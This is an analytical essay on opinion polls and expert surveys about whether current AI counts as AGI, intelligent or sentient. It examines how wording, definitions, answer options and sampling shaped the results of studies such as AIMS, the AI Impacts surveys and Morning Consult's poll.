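Another approach is to see which mental abilities people group together. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) describes the 2023 AIMS supplement, in which respondents rated the extent to which large language models had each of 14 capacities. The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for ratings that rise and fall together. If people simply had a high or low opinion of the models' mental abilities overall, a single factor would account for all 14 ratings. A single factor fitted badly, with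 an error score of 0.174, where 0.08 or less counts as good. Three factors brought the score down to 0.060.

One factor covered thinking and getting on with people, including being rational, thinking analytically and being friendly. Another covered self-direction, such as having motives and seeking power. The last consisted of having feelings and experiencing emotions, which mean almost the same thing and so would have gone together whatever people thought of AI. The slightly negative weight (−0.31) of thinking analytically on the feelings factor is more informative. Allowing for the other two factors, people who saw more feeling in language models tended to see a little less analytical thought. A later paper, *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025), also treats attributions of experience as distinct from attributions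 of intelligence, such as reasoning and planning.

But the beliefs are somewhat related. Dreksler and colleagues asked whether AI could reach human-level performance at various tasks without subjective experience. Most of the public thought it would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. A majority of AI researchers did not think so for any of the tasks. If AGI has to be able to do every job a person can, much of the public would expect an AGI to be conscious. These people could be impressed by everything a chatbot produces and still deny that it is AGI because they don't believe it feels anything.

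General enthusiasm for AI may also lead people to believe both that it is conscious and that it is AGI, which would make the two beliefs look more closely related than they are. In the AIMS supplement, people who saw more mind in language models also trusted AI more and felt more positive about it.

### Why a poll on sentience cannot stand in for a poll on AGI

Polls on AGI are scarcer than polls on AI in general, but sentience polls are not a reliable substitute. Around the time in 2023 when 21% of Americans said that AGI existed, 8% thought AI felt pain, 10% called ChatGPT sentient and 20% said that some AI was sentient. The last figure is close to the AGI figure only by coincidence, since about half of that 20% did not think that ChatGPT, the best-known AI, was sentient.

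Trends in belief about AI sentience would also be a misleading guide to belief about AGI. The AIMS share barely moved between 2021 and 2024, but this doesn't show that the public noticed no progress towards AGI. Better performance at mathematics or programming is evidence of what a machine can do, but it is much weaker evidence that the machine feels anything, and no evidence at all to someone who thinks only living things can have feelings. The share of people who believe AGI exists could therefore rise steeply while the share who believe AI is sentient stayed flat.

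Belief that AI is conscious is also a poor proxy for belief that it is AGI among experts, and probably a worse one than among the public. Most AI researchers think a machine could match people at demanding work without having any experiences, so their median estimate of a 1% chance of conscious AI in 2024 doesn't show how intelligent they thought AI was.

People also differ on how each kind of AI should be treated. In a survey by Dupont and colleagues, 20% said an AI with human-level intelligence should be treated equally, while 29% said this of an AI that could feel pain as a human does. A respondent who hesitates to call AI sentient may be thinking about what we would then owe it, which is less of a concern for someone deciding whether it is AGI.

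The AIMS supplement could show how far the beliefs overlap. Its respondents answered both questions, and the researchers have published the data, so anyone could count how many people said that sentient AI and AGI both already existed. The count would still depend on what respondents took the undefined term "AGI" to mean.

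## What do AI researchers say about today's systems?

In a survey conducted between November 2024 and January 2025, 29% of researchers agreed that systems built on large language models (LLMs) are intelligent, and 71% disagreed. This appears to be the closest thing to a published poll of specialists on whether existing AI is AGI, but the questionnaire used the word "intelligent" and did not mention AGI. Two other surveys, from 2022 and 2025, included questions about AGI, but these were about where the field was heading, not whether AGI had already arrived.

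### The question about intelligence

For *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed people from many fields that use the word "intelligence". The largest groups came from natural language processing (NLP, the study of how computers handle human language), machine learning, neuroscience and computational linguistics. The team advertised the survey on Bluesky and LinkedIn, on seven academic mailing lists and within research groups they knew. Of the 303 people who finished it, 240 worked or studied in academia and 59 worked in industry, with some in both. Most worked in north-western Europe or North America. The best-known systems at the time were GPT-4o and o1, so respondents were not judging systems comparable to GPT-6 Astra.

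The margin of error is about 5 points for 29% of 300 people, but these were volunteers who were probably more interested than usual in intelligence, as Højer and colleagues acknowledge. Another 86 people started the survey but didn't finish it, many of them leaving just after the background questions. Højer and colleagues suspect that even interested researchers find it hard to specify what they mean by intelligence. This may explain why they left, although people also abandon online questionnaires because they are bored or busy.

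The main question was "Do you agree that current LLM-based systems are intelligent?" A later question was whether future systems "based on similar technology" would meet the respondent's criteria if current systems did not.

| | Strongly agree | Agree | Disagree | Strongly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current LLM-based systems are intelligent | 3% | 27% | 40% | 31% |
| Future systems based on similar technology will be | 7% | 33% | 44% | 16% |

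(The first two figures in the top row add up to 30% instead of 29% because of rounding.) Ten times as many people strongly disagreed as strongly agreed.

The scale had no middle or "not sure" option, which some respondents resented. One wrote that LLMs understood language better than any earlier system, but that "there is no threshold that separates 'intelligent' from 'unintelligent'". That person still had to choose a side or skip the question. The 71% therefore probably includes people who thought the systems somewhat intelligent, and the 29% may include people with similar views.

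The bottom row of the table roughly indicates what the same people might say today, if the models of 2026 still count as similar technology to the future systems they were asked to imagine. About 40% expected those systems to be intelligent. If everyone who said yes about the systems of the time also said yes about future ones, only about 15% of the sceptics (11 of the 71 percentage points) thought better versions would change their answer. But nobody had described the future systems to the respondents, and some may have changed their minds after working with a real one.

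If these respondents took "artificial general intelligence" literally, at most 29% of them would have said that AGI existed. The share could have been far lower, because they would have had to consider a system general as well as intelligent. But someone with a purely economic definition, like the one in OpenAI's charter, could call a system AGI because of the work it does without regarding it as intelligent.

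### What researchers think is missing

Højer and colleagues used a well-known collection of about 70 definitions of intelligence, along with other literature, to identify ten recurring criteria, and gave each a short working definition. They added three more that respondents could define for themselves. Respondents ticked the criteria relevant to their own use of the word "intelligence", and later ticked those that current LLM-based systems lacked.

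| Criterion | Meaning given in the survey | Relevant | Lacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | Handling new types of data and situations | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability | Making sense of new environments or handling novel tasks | 83% | 55% |
| Reasoning | Logical inference | 83% | 59% |
| Knowledge acquisition | Gaining knowledge and skills | 79% | 44% |
| Problem solving | Solving specific problems in a familiar domain | 74% | 32% |
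| Planning | Anticipating events and organising actions by a strategy | 70% | 58% |
| Perception | Extracting useful information from the environment and acting on it | 63% | 47% |
| Language understanding | Respondent's own | 57% | 36% |
| Creativity | Respondent's own | 56% | 50% |
| Goal achievement | Accomplishing defined objectives | 55% | 32% |
| Interaction with environment | Being embedded in a physical or virtual environment | 45% | 43% |
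| Consciousness | Respondent's own | 35% | 63% |
| Embodiment | Being situated in a physical environment | 23% | 53% |

More than four in five chose generalization, adaptability and reasoning, and the choices barely differed by field, career stage or type of employer. This is more agreement than one might expect about a term with 70 definitions, though generalization and adaptability are nearly the same, since both involve coping with what is new. People who chose one tended to choose the other, more so than for any other pair of criteria.

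For each of the three criteria, more than half of the respondents said that current systems lacked it. This fits with the 71% who said that the systems were not intelligent. But only 59% said that reasoning was missing, so at least 12% of the sample called the systems unintelligent without marking reasoning as missing. Some of them no doubt thought that another criterion was missing. Others may have thought that the systems could reason a little, but not well enough, which they could not indicate with a tick box.

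An unticked box is also poor evidence that a respondent thought LLMs had the ability. ChatGPT has no body, yet 47% of respondents did not tick embodiment as something it lacks. They may have ticked only the gaps that mattered to them, or hurried through the list. So the shares in the last column probably understate how many people would have said "lacking" if asked about each criterion separately.

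The same problem weakens a comparison that Højer and colleagues make with an earlier survey. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) found NLP researchers almost evenly split on whether a model trained only on text could understand language. Højer and colleagues infer that opinion has changed since then, because only 36% of their respondents ticked language understanding as lacking. But the remaining 64% includes everyone who left the box empty for any reason. The earlier question was also about what some model could do, given enough data and computing power, while the later one was about existing models. Opinion may well have changed, but comparing these two figures doesn't show that it did.

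Højer and colleagues also gave respondents a list of living things and machines and asked which they considered intelligent. Almost everyone ticked average human adults. LLM-based chatbots such as ChatGPT received fewer ticks than ants but more than amoebas. They also received more than the other machines on the list, including self-driving cars and chess programs. Their lead over autonomous agents built on the same models was slight, although an agent can do more.

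This ranking shows how many researchers called each thing intelligent, not how intelligent they thought it was. Someone could believe that ChatGPT outperforms an ant at almost every task anyone would set it, and still call only the ant intelligent because the ant perceives its surroundings and adapts to them. "Intelligent" is therefore not simply a weaker version of "AGI". Many of these researchers considered an ant intelligent, though no ant comes close to matching a human across most cognitive tasks.

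It is not obvious what evidence would have changed the sceptics' minds. Asked which tests measure intelligence, 62% said that no adequate test existed. The most popular tests, chosen by 37%, were generalization tests, which check whether a system can handle problems unlike those in its training. Højer and colleagues give the example of the ARC challenge, the first in the series of benchmarks that led to ARC-AGI-3, on which GPT-6 Astra did so well in September 2026. Astra's scores would give researchers who favoured such tests some reason to reconsider, but the majority, who trusted no existing test, had not committed to accepting any score as proof.

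### Which researchers said yes

Senior researchers were the most sceptical. About 23% of them agreed that current systems were intelligent, compared with about 48% of postdocs and 56% of students. The groups chose much the same criteria for intelligence, so the choice of criteria does not explain the gap. They might still have disagreed about how much reasoning or adaptability intelligence requires, or about how much the models had.

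The evidence for this difference is weaker than it looks from the percentages. Cramér's V, which measures the strength of an association from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), was 0.164. If career stage made no difference, about 1 in 30 surveys would still show a gap at least this large by chance. Højer and colleagues tested many such comparisons, so a few are likely to produce results like this by chance.

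If the difference between early-career and senior researchers is real, the overall result depends heavily on how many of each are in the sample. Suppose the sample contains only these two groups, and 52% of early-career researchers and 23% of senior researchers say yes. If a fifth of the sample is early-career, the overall share saying yes is 0.2 × 52 + 0.8 × 23, or about 29%. If half is early-career, the share is 0.5 × 52 + 0.5 × 23, or about 38%, which is about 9 points higher even though nobody has changed their mind.

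This simplified example leaves out junior faculty and junior staff in industry, and its 52% is the midpoint between the figures for postdocs and students, which assumes equal numbers of each. An even mix is quite realistic, though. Students made up 53% of the members of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main society for NLP research, in the summer of 2021, according to membership statistics cited by Michael and colleagues. No weighting formula can settle whether a student's opinion should count for as much as a professor's.

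The differences between fields were somewhat larger, with an association of 0.270. About 45% of cognitive scientists and of computational social scientists thought the systems were intelligent, compared with about 14% of computational linguists. Human-computer interaction was the only field with a majority in favour, at 60%, but only eight people from it took part, so one different answer would change the figure by more than 12 points. Among people who gave "AI" as their field, 73% did not call the systems intelligent, close to the 71% of the whole sample, although Højer and colleagues place this group among the most sceptical.

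Respondents' views also varied with their research goals. When asked to choose one or more goals, 72.5% said they wanted to add to scientific knowledge, 58.1% to build something useful, and 16.2% to create technology that met their own notion of intelligence. Those trying to create intelligent technology were more likely to think that LLMs were already intelligent, while those who studied technology's effects on society were more likely to strongly disagree that they were. Wanting to build an intelligent machine may make researchers more inclined to see current models as intelligent, but being impressed by the models may also lead researchers to choose that goal. The survey results are consistent with both explanations.

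### What researchers believed in 2022, and what they thought others believed

Michael and colleagues ran their survey, the NLP Community Metasurvey, in May and June 2022, about six months before ChatGPT's release. The best-known models at the time were GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. They recruited through the ACL's mailing list, its annual conference, Twitter and personal contacts, and kept the answers of 327 people who had co-authored at least two papers at ACL venues in the previous three years. These were about 5% of those who qualified. Americans were over-represented, at 58% of the sample but 35% of the ACL's members.

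Respondents agreed or disagreed with a series of statements, and the percentages exclude those who declined to take a side. 57% agreed that recent large-scale models were "significant steps toward the development of AGI", and 58% agreed that understanding AGI's possible development, benefits and risks should be a priority for the field. Among those who thought AGI should be a priority, 74% saw recent work as progress towards it, compared with 37% of those who did not.

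Michael and colleagues deliberately left AGI undefined, because any definition would have put some respondents off, and told people to use the term as they thought the field should use it. The 57% therefore includes people with many different ideas of how far away AGI was. Respondents could also see a significant step towards AGI and still think most of the distance remained. In 2022, when models could barely hold a conversation, it was more natural to ask about steps towards AGI than to ask whether it had arrived.

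Just over half of respondents (51%) agreed that some model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Support rose to 67% for a model that could also learn from images or from sensors and physical actions. Both statements were about what some model could do, so a respondent could agree with them and still think that GPT-3 understood nothing.

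Unusually, the survey also asked respondents to predict how many of their colleagues would agree with each statement. Their biggest error was about scaling. On average, they predicted that 47% would agree that scaled-up versions of existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP, given the resources that might exist this century, but only 17% did. They also underestimated how many colleagues thought that explicit linguistic structure, or assumptions built in by experts, would be necessary.

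Part of this error probably comes from how people made their predictions. They chose one of five ranges, from 0–20% to 80–100%, and the researchers averaged the midpoints. People who picked a range at random would produce an average of 50%. Guessing therefore pulls predictions towards the middle, which makes the field look well informed on evenly split issues and badly informed on lopsided ones. Respondents predicted that 49% would say text-only models could understand language, and the real figure was 51%, but guesswork could have contributed to this close match. Still, many respondents evidently chose one of the higher ranges for a view held by 17%, and guesswork alone would not make that view look popular to them.

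People who were more confident in their predictions were not more accurate. Those who called themselves completely confident had the largest average error, about 21 points, though most of the differences between groups were too small to be statistically significant. A prominent researcher who sincerely tells a reporter what "most people in the field" think about AGI may still be wrong by a wide margin.

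### Why the AAAI result is not a vote on current models

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), a scientific society covering all areas of AI research, published a report by 24 experienced researchers on 17 topics, including reasoning, robots and AGI. It also surveyed its wider community. Of the 475 respondents, two-thirds were mainly in academia, 19% were in corporate research, about a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

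In the best-known result, 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up existing AI systems would produce AGI. The Decoder reported this under the headline *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, although the result is about AI systems in general. Live Science's headline, *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, went further and made a judgement about a research strategy sound like one about the models themselves. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* was closer to the survey question, which was about a path to AGI.

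Sceptics in the AAAI survey were researchers who doubted that more data and computing power would be enough to reach human level, whatever they thought of current models. For example, a researcher who thought the models of early 2025 were already close to human level, but expected scaling to be insufficient to close the gap, would have counted as more sceptical than one who thought the models were primitive but expected scaling to transform them within a decade.

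Respondents who believed that AGI already existed, if they answered consistently, would be among the 24% who did not call success unlikely, so that figure is a rough upper limit on their share. Most of the 24% presumably expected AGI in the future, so the share who thought it had already arrived must have been much smaller. Like the 29% in Højer and colleagues' survey, this limit is too loose to show whether one researcher in six believed AGI already existed or hardly anyone did.

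The number of people the 76% represents is also uncertain. Live Science treated it as a share of all 475 respondents, but respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% answered on reasoning and only 31% on embodied AI (AI with a physical body). If as few people answered the AGI questions as answered those on embodied AI, the 76% would be about 110 researchers instead of about 360. Those who answered would also be the researchers most interested in AGI, whether as enthusiasts or critics.

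Answers about reasoning help explain the doubts about scaling. Of those who answered, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to come from symbolic AI, in which a program works through explicit facts and rules. Someone who believes that will not expect larger neural networks to be enough on their own. But what counts as scaling is unclear. OpenAI introduced o1 while the AAAI panel was preparing its report. One respondent could have seen the model's longer reasoning as an extension of the current approach, and another as the kind of new idea that approach needed. They could later agree that AGI had arrived but disagree about whether scaling had produced it.

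Only a minority of respondents were confident in scaling in either survey: 17% were confident in 2022, and 76% were doubtful in the AAAI survey. The two results do not form a trend, because the 2022 question was about solving NLP problems with a century's worth of resources and the AAAI question was about reaching AGI.

The AAAI report comes closest to judging existing systems in its chapter on embodied AI. Panel members, not survey respondents, wrote there that nobody could yet build a machine that acts in a physical environment and matches people at a wide variety of tasks, though the field might already have some or even most of the necessary parts. Someone who defines AGI only by work done at a computer could accept this and still say that AGI exists.

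### The missing survey of 2026

No survey published in 2026 appears to have asked AI researchers directly whether current models are AGI. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), expert surveys have mostly asked for the probability or date of a future milestone. The large surveys by the research group AI Impacts are of this kind. Such questions made sense when every specialist assumed AGI lay in the future, but they are less suitable now that some say it has arrived.

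*Position* (2026), a paper from May on AI agents as a path to AGI, states that "very few researchers firmly admit that AGI has come", without a survey to support it. The claim is plausible, but the 2022 predictions about scaling are a reason to be cautious about researchers' sense of what their colleagues think. The paper also quotes two prominent specialists, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who wrote in 2023 that models such as ChatGPT had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. Norvig later contributed to the AAAI report's chapter on AGI, so that report's contributors did not all agree either.

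The closest thing to a 2026 survey about current systems is a very small poll in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). Before running an experiment, twelve of the paper's co-authors, who work on AI research, evaluation and policy, estimated the chance that the best AI agents as of June 2026 could take an open research question and produce a paper that met a moderate standard. The researchers who had originally worked on the question would be the judges. Two of the twelve put the chance at 10% or less, five at 20–30% and four at 40–60%.

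These estimates can be checked against what the agents then do, unlike answers about whether a system is AGI when the term is undefined. But they cover only one difficult kind of work, and many capable people could not write an acceptable research paper either. An expert who gave the agents a 20% chance of success might or might not have called them AGI, depending on whether the expert was comparing them with an ordinary adult or a professional scientist.

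## How much do the wording and the supplied definition change the answer?

In an October 2023 survey, AI researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047. Other researchers in the survey were asked about every occupation instead, and they put the 50% date at 2116. The survey assigned the two questions at random, so the 69-year gap must come from the questionnaire. These are forecasts, so they are only indirect evidence about whether AI is AGI now. But polls about current AI differ from one another in many of the same ways, and the forecasts give some idea of how much those differences could change the results.

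### Every task or every occupation

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2023 wave of a survey series by the research group AI Impacts. The respondents were 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Of these, 1,714 gave forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another 774 gave forecasts for full automation of labour, which arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions told respondents to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

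In every wave of the survey, the forecast dates for when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people and when they will be able to do every job have been decades apart. The two dates ought to be close together, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the first wave, called the questions "logically similar".

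| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap | Systems at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years | AlphaGo |
| June–August 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | GPT-3, PaLM |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | GPT-4 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | GPT-4o, o1 |

The bottom row comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the latest wave of the AI Impacts survey. AI Impacts published that wave in September 2026, about 21 months after the fieldwork. It had invited 19,874 researchers, and 2,052 replied. After removing people invited by mistake, it analysed the answers of 1,580, none of whom had seen a system like GPT-6 Astra when they answered.

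One possible cause of the gap is that respondents think differently about jobs than about tasks, perhaps because a job brings to mind a whole person with responsibilities and colleagues. Another is that the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue "without major negative disruption", while the full-automation question did not. Someone who fears a war or a long ban on AI research would give a later date for full automation for that reason alone.

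A final possible cause is question order. Before estimating when full automation would happen, respondents estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then had to name an occupation they expected to be among the last automated and estimate a date for it. Someone who had just answered 2120 for priests, for example, could not consistently answer 2060 for all occupations. Respondents asked about HLMI did not have to name the hardest task.

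Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap, and according to Portfolio, the team behind the latest wave does not know either. Random assignment shows that something in the second set of questions pushed the dates back, but not which part. AI Impacts could find out by asking some respondents the full-automation question without first asking about the occupations.

Even careful readers can misunderstand the full-automation question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says the question produces a later date because it requires "not just capability but also economic deployment", but the questionnaire told respondents to ignore deployment. If analysts can miss that instruction, some respondents probably did too.

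The two questions ask for nearly the same thing, so there is no obvious reason to treat either answer as what researchers really think. A reanalysis, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pools them and arrives at 2073. It also combines the forecasts differently. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average reached 50%. With that method, a minority who think an event very unlikely can make the later dates much later. In the reanalysis's version of the earlier method, the chance of full automation does not reach 80% until 2843. The pooled forecast uses medians, which limit the effect of extreme answers, and reaches 80% in 2103.

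According to the reanalysis, the HLMI result has also been far more widely reported than the one for full automation. Newspaper readers who know that experts expect human-level AI in the 2040s have therefore probably not heard the later forecast for full automation.

### A year or a probability

AI Impacts ran a second experiment on the same people, which is easier to interpret because the definition stayed the same. Half of the respondents gave the probability of HLMI within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. In 2023, the first group's answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, while the second group's put it 17 years away.

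The difference is likely due to hints in the questions. Asking when the chance will reach 90% implies that it eventually will, so even a doubter has to choose a date. People asked for the chance in ten years' time get no such suggestion, and those without a firm view can write down a cautious 10% or 20%. People may also take the years offered as a guide to what the researchers consider reasonable.

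This effect makes it hard to say how far away researchers think HLMI is, but it affects comparisons over time less. Even the later of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was sooner than the combined answer of 37 years in 2022. No mixture of the two versions could have produced 37 years, so opinion had evidently moved. Such comparisons are only valid if the wording stays the same. In its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts declines to compare much of its data directly with a 2019 survey by other researchers, who had changed the definition of HLMI.

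### From forecasts to the present

Saying that AGI already exists amounts to giving it a date of now, the earliest possible forecast. In 2023, the wording affected even the early forecasts. Researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027, four years ahead, and full automation a 10% chance by 2037, fourteen years ahead. This gap is much smaller in years than the gap at 50%, but at both levels the wait for full automation is three to four times as long as the wait for HLMI. It would be surprising if wording that changes forecasts this much had no effect on how many people choose "already". The size of that effect can't be calculated from the forecasts, because hardly anyone in 2023 thought that machines could already do every task.

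An older survey shows that forecasts can depend heavily on whether a definition requires nearly all tasks or practically every one. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent gave an even chance that AI could do 90% of the tasks people are paid for within 25 years and 99% within 50, so the higher threshold doubled the forecast time.

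They also asked what share of paid human tasks machines could feasibly do at the time. The median answer was 21.5%, but this was four years before ChatGPT, so the figure shouldn't be applied to 2026. Unlike asking whether AI is AGI, this question doesn't require respondents to decide how much is enough. A rise to 60% in a later survey would clearly mean that respondents thought machines could do more, whereas a rise in the share saying "AGI exists" could also mean that they had lowered their standard.

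Surveys of experts usually ask only for forecasts, but one recent online poll asked 103 AI researchers whether AGI already exists. The publication Cybernews ran the poll from 1 to 9 October 2026, about a month after Astra's release, according to Playtech's Romanian news report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for. Under that definition, 23 respondents (22.3%) said AGI already existed. Because the sample is small, the margin of error is about 8 points, not counting any bias in who took part.

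The same researchers were also asked about superintelligence, defined in the survey as far surpassing the best human experts across a wide range of intellectual fields. Only 5.9% said that it existed. Since the same people were judging the same technology, the drop from 22.3% to 5.9% gives some idea of how a higher standard affects whether people say something already exists. But the name changed along with the standard, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the definition. Some people may be reluctant to say that "superintelligence" exists, however it is defined.

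The definition is generous in one respect, since it requires only a wide range of intellectual tasks, not all of them, and no physical ones. Even so, more than three-quarters of these researchers did not say that AGI existed. Some presumably thought that current systems fell short of even this standard, while others may have answered from their own idea of AGI and paid little attention to the supplied definition.

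The answers weakly suggest that people did not apply the definition very strictly. Only 20 people (19.4%) said that current methods were sufficient for AGI, so at least three of the 23 who said AGI existed did not give that answer. They may have said instead that current methods could be sufficient.

### How Morning Consult reached 70%

Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #2304010* (April 2023) found that seven in ten American adults believed current AI tools were "capable of achieving" AGI. A few weeks earlier, Public First had found that 21% thought human-level AGI had arrived. Morning Consult published its full questionnaire, which explains much of the difference.

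Morning Consult surveyed 2,203 adults from 3 to 6 April, less than a month after GPT-4's release. It defined AGI for respondents as a machine's ability to do "any tasks that a human is capable of". It then told them that some technology companies had claimed their AI showed signs of AGI, and that well-known people including Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak had called for a pause on AI innovation. Finally, it asked whether existing AI tools "are capable of the following", and the first item listed was "Achieving artificial general intelligence".

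| Answer | Achieving AGI | Achieving singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, definitely | 21% | 16% |
| Yes, probably | 49% | 45% |
| No, probably not | 19% | 26% |
| No, definitely not | 11% | 13% |

The phrase "capable of achieving" probably matters most, because it can describe potential as well as present ability. Someone who thought that ChatGPT was far from human level, but that tools like it would get there, could truthfully answer yes. Morning Consult seems to have read its own question this way, since its write-up, *Most of the Public Believes Artificial Intelligence Tools Can Achieve Singularity*, has a subheading about what AI tools "could" achieve.

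The answers on singularity support that reading. Morning Consult defined singularity as the point at which AGI exceeds human intelligence, and 61% said existing tools were capable of achieving it. When YouGov asked a year later about AI becoming more intelligent than people, only 14% chose "It already is", so most of the 61% were surely thinking of the future.

If respondents had taken the definition literally, they should have found it hard to say yes even to a question about AI's potential. "Any tasks that a human is capable of" includes physical tasks such as plumbing, childbirth and dancing, and Morning Consult was asking about "AI tools" such as chatbots. The write-up uses an easier standard, describing AGI as understanding or learning any *intellectual* task that humans can. Its readers would naturally assume that respondents had seen that description.

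The introduction may also have raised the share of yes answers. It tells people who know little about the subject that companies have seen signs of AGI and that famous people are worried enough to want a pause, but it includes no reasons for doubt. Many respondents will reasonably have relied on this, since it was the only information they had.

### People without an opinion

Morning Consult offered no "don't know" option, although 40% of its respondents had heard little or nothing about AGI. The published tables show roughly how these people answered. Of the 2,203 respondents, 1,362 had heard at least something about AGI or the singularity. Subtracting their answers from the totals leaves 841 people who had heard little or nothing about either. About 55% of them said existing tools were capable of achieving AGI, and four in five of those chose "probably".

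People who had first met the term a minute earlier may have answered "Yes, probably" when they had no idea. If "don't know" had been an option, and everyone in this group who answered "probably", yes or no, had chosen it, the overall share saying yes would have fallen from 70% to 54%. That estimate is only illustrative, because some of these people will have had a real hunch, and some of the better-informed group would have chosen "don't know" too.

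People do choose "don't know" when a poll offers it. In the AIMS survey, nearly four in ten were not sure whether sentient AI existed. But some people choose it to save effort, even though they would have given a considered answer if pressed. A poll with the option therefore shows how many people have an opinion they are ready to state, while a poll without it shows which way everyone leans. Both results are useful, but they are not directly comparable.

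Some people also tend to agree with whatever they read, out of politeness or because disagreeing takes more thought. Survey researchers call this acquiescence. It could have affected the survey by Højer and colleagues, which asked researchers whether they agreed that current language-model systems were intelligent. If 10% of respondents agreed with every statement and the rest answered sincerely, the reported 29% agreement would mean that only about 21% of the sincere respondents agreed ((29 − 10) ÷ 90). An easy check would be to give half the sample the opposite statement, that current systems are *not* intelligent. If everyone answered sincerely, the share agreeing with one statement would be about the same as the share disagreeing with the other.

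A tendency to say yes to any survey question does not by itself explain the Morning Consult result. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 66% said that existing tools were capable of achieving AGI, but just over a third said they were capable of achieving sentience.

### Two claims in one question

Some survey questions cannot measure whether people believe AGI exists because they combine that claim with another. Suppose a pollster asks people whether they agree that "AGI already exists, but companies are hiding it". Jensen Huang, who announced on X that AGI had arrived, should disagree because he thinks nobody is hiding it. Gary Marcus, who thinks AGI doesn't exist, should give the same answer.

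If 20% of respondents agree, at least 20% believe that AGI exists, assuming they read the whole sentence. But the share who believe it exists could be far higher, and some of the 20% may have been expressing distrust of technology companies without thinking much about AGI. A survey could avoid this problem by asking whether AGI exists and then asking those who say yes whether companies are being open about it.

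### "Almost all" and "the median human"

Small words in a definition can also make a large difference. *High-level machine intelligence*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reports a 2018 survey in which Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans for the probability of HLMI in 10, 20 and 50 years. They used the same term as AI Impacts but defined it much more weakly, as machines that outperform "the median human" of today at "almost all" of the tasks that now matter to the economy.

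"Almost all" allows a few failures. Comparing machines with the median human makes the definition even easier to meet than it seems, because the median human cannot fly a plane, remove an appendix or translate Finnish. A machine could do any of these badly and still beat the median human. AI Impacts compared machines with human workers, which for surgery means surgeons. The two standards are similar only for tasks that nearly everyone can do, like driving or answering the phone.

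The median respondent gave a 54% chance of HLMI by 2028. When Zhang and Dafoe combined the forecasts using AI Impacts' method, the public's forecast reached a 50% chance in 2026, compared with 2061 in the 2016 forecast by AI researchers. GovAI acknowledges that the definitions differed but suspects that this does not explain the 35-year gap.

A difference in definition could account for a gap this large. In AI Impacts' own 2016 experiment, asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the researchers' date by 75 years, and those two questions are closer in meaning than the two definitions of HLMI.

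The other reason is a pilot survey from July 2017, which according to GovAI used AI Impacts' definition and found similar results. But the definition GovAI prints describes systems that operate "with the intelligence of an average human being" and complete tasks as successfully as the average person can. This is much less demanding than AI Impacts' definition, which requires doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Unless GovAI has printed the wrong text, the pilot did not test whether the public would still give early dates under the experts' definition.

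The pilot suggests that the public may not pay close attention to definitions. Its respondents gave a median chance of 44% after ten years, compared with 54% in the main survey, although the pilot's definition (matching an average person) sounds no harder to meet than the main survey's (beating the median human at almost everything). Different people took the two surveys, so the 10-point difference could easily come from the samples. Zhang and Dafoe would have had to give each definition to a random half of the same sample to isolate the effect of the wording.

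### What counts as AI in the first place

Judging whether AI is generally intelligent requires some idea of what AI is, and experts differ even on that. For *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2020), Krafft, Young and colleagues surveyed AI researchers twice in 2019, with 98 usable responses in May and 86 in July. They also analysed the definitions in published policy documents.

In the first survey, researchers rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that each of six technologies was based on AI: Siri, the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, automated number-plate readers, software that compares police booking photos, infrared cameras and, presumably as a check, binoculars. In the second survey, they chose between four types of definition, which differed in whether they compared machines with humans or with an ideal of rationality, and in whether they concerned thinking or behaviour.

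Krafft and colleagues found that researchers preferred definitions about technical functions, while policy documents tended to compare machines with human thinking and behaviour. The choice affects which machines count as AI. A European Commission definition covers systems that analyse their environment and act with some autonomy to achieve specific goals. A Roomba does that when it steers around furniture, so AI already exists by this definition. Deutsche Telekom defined AI as the imitation of human intelligence processes by machines. It would be hard to argue that a Roomba imitates human thought, and AI in this sense may not exist yet.

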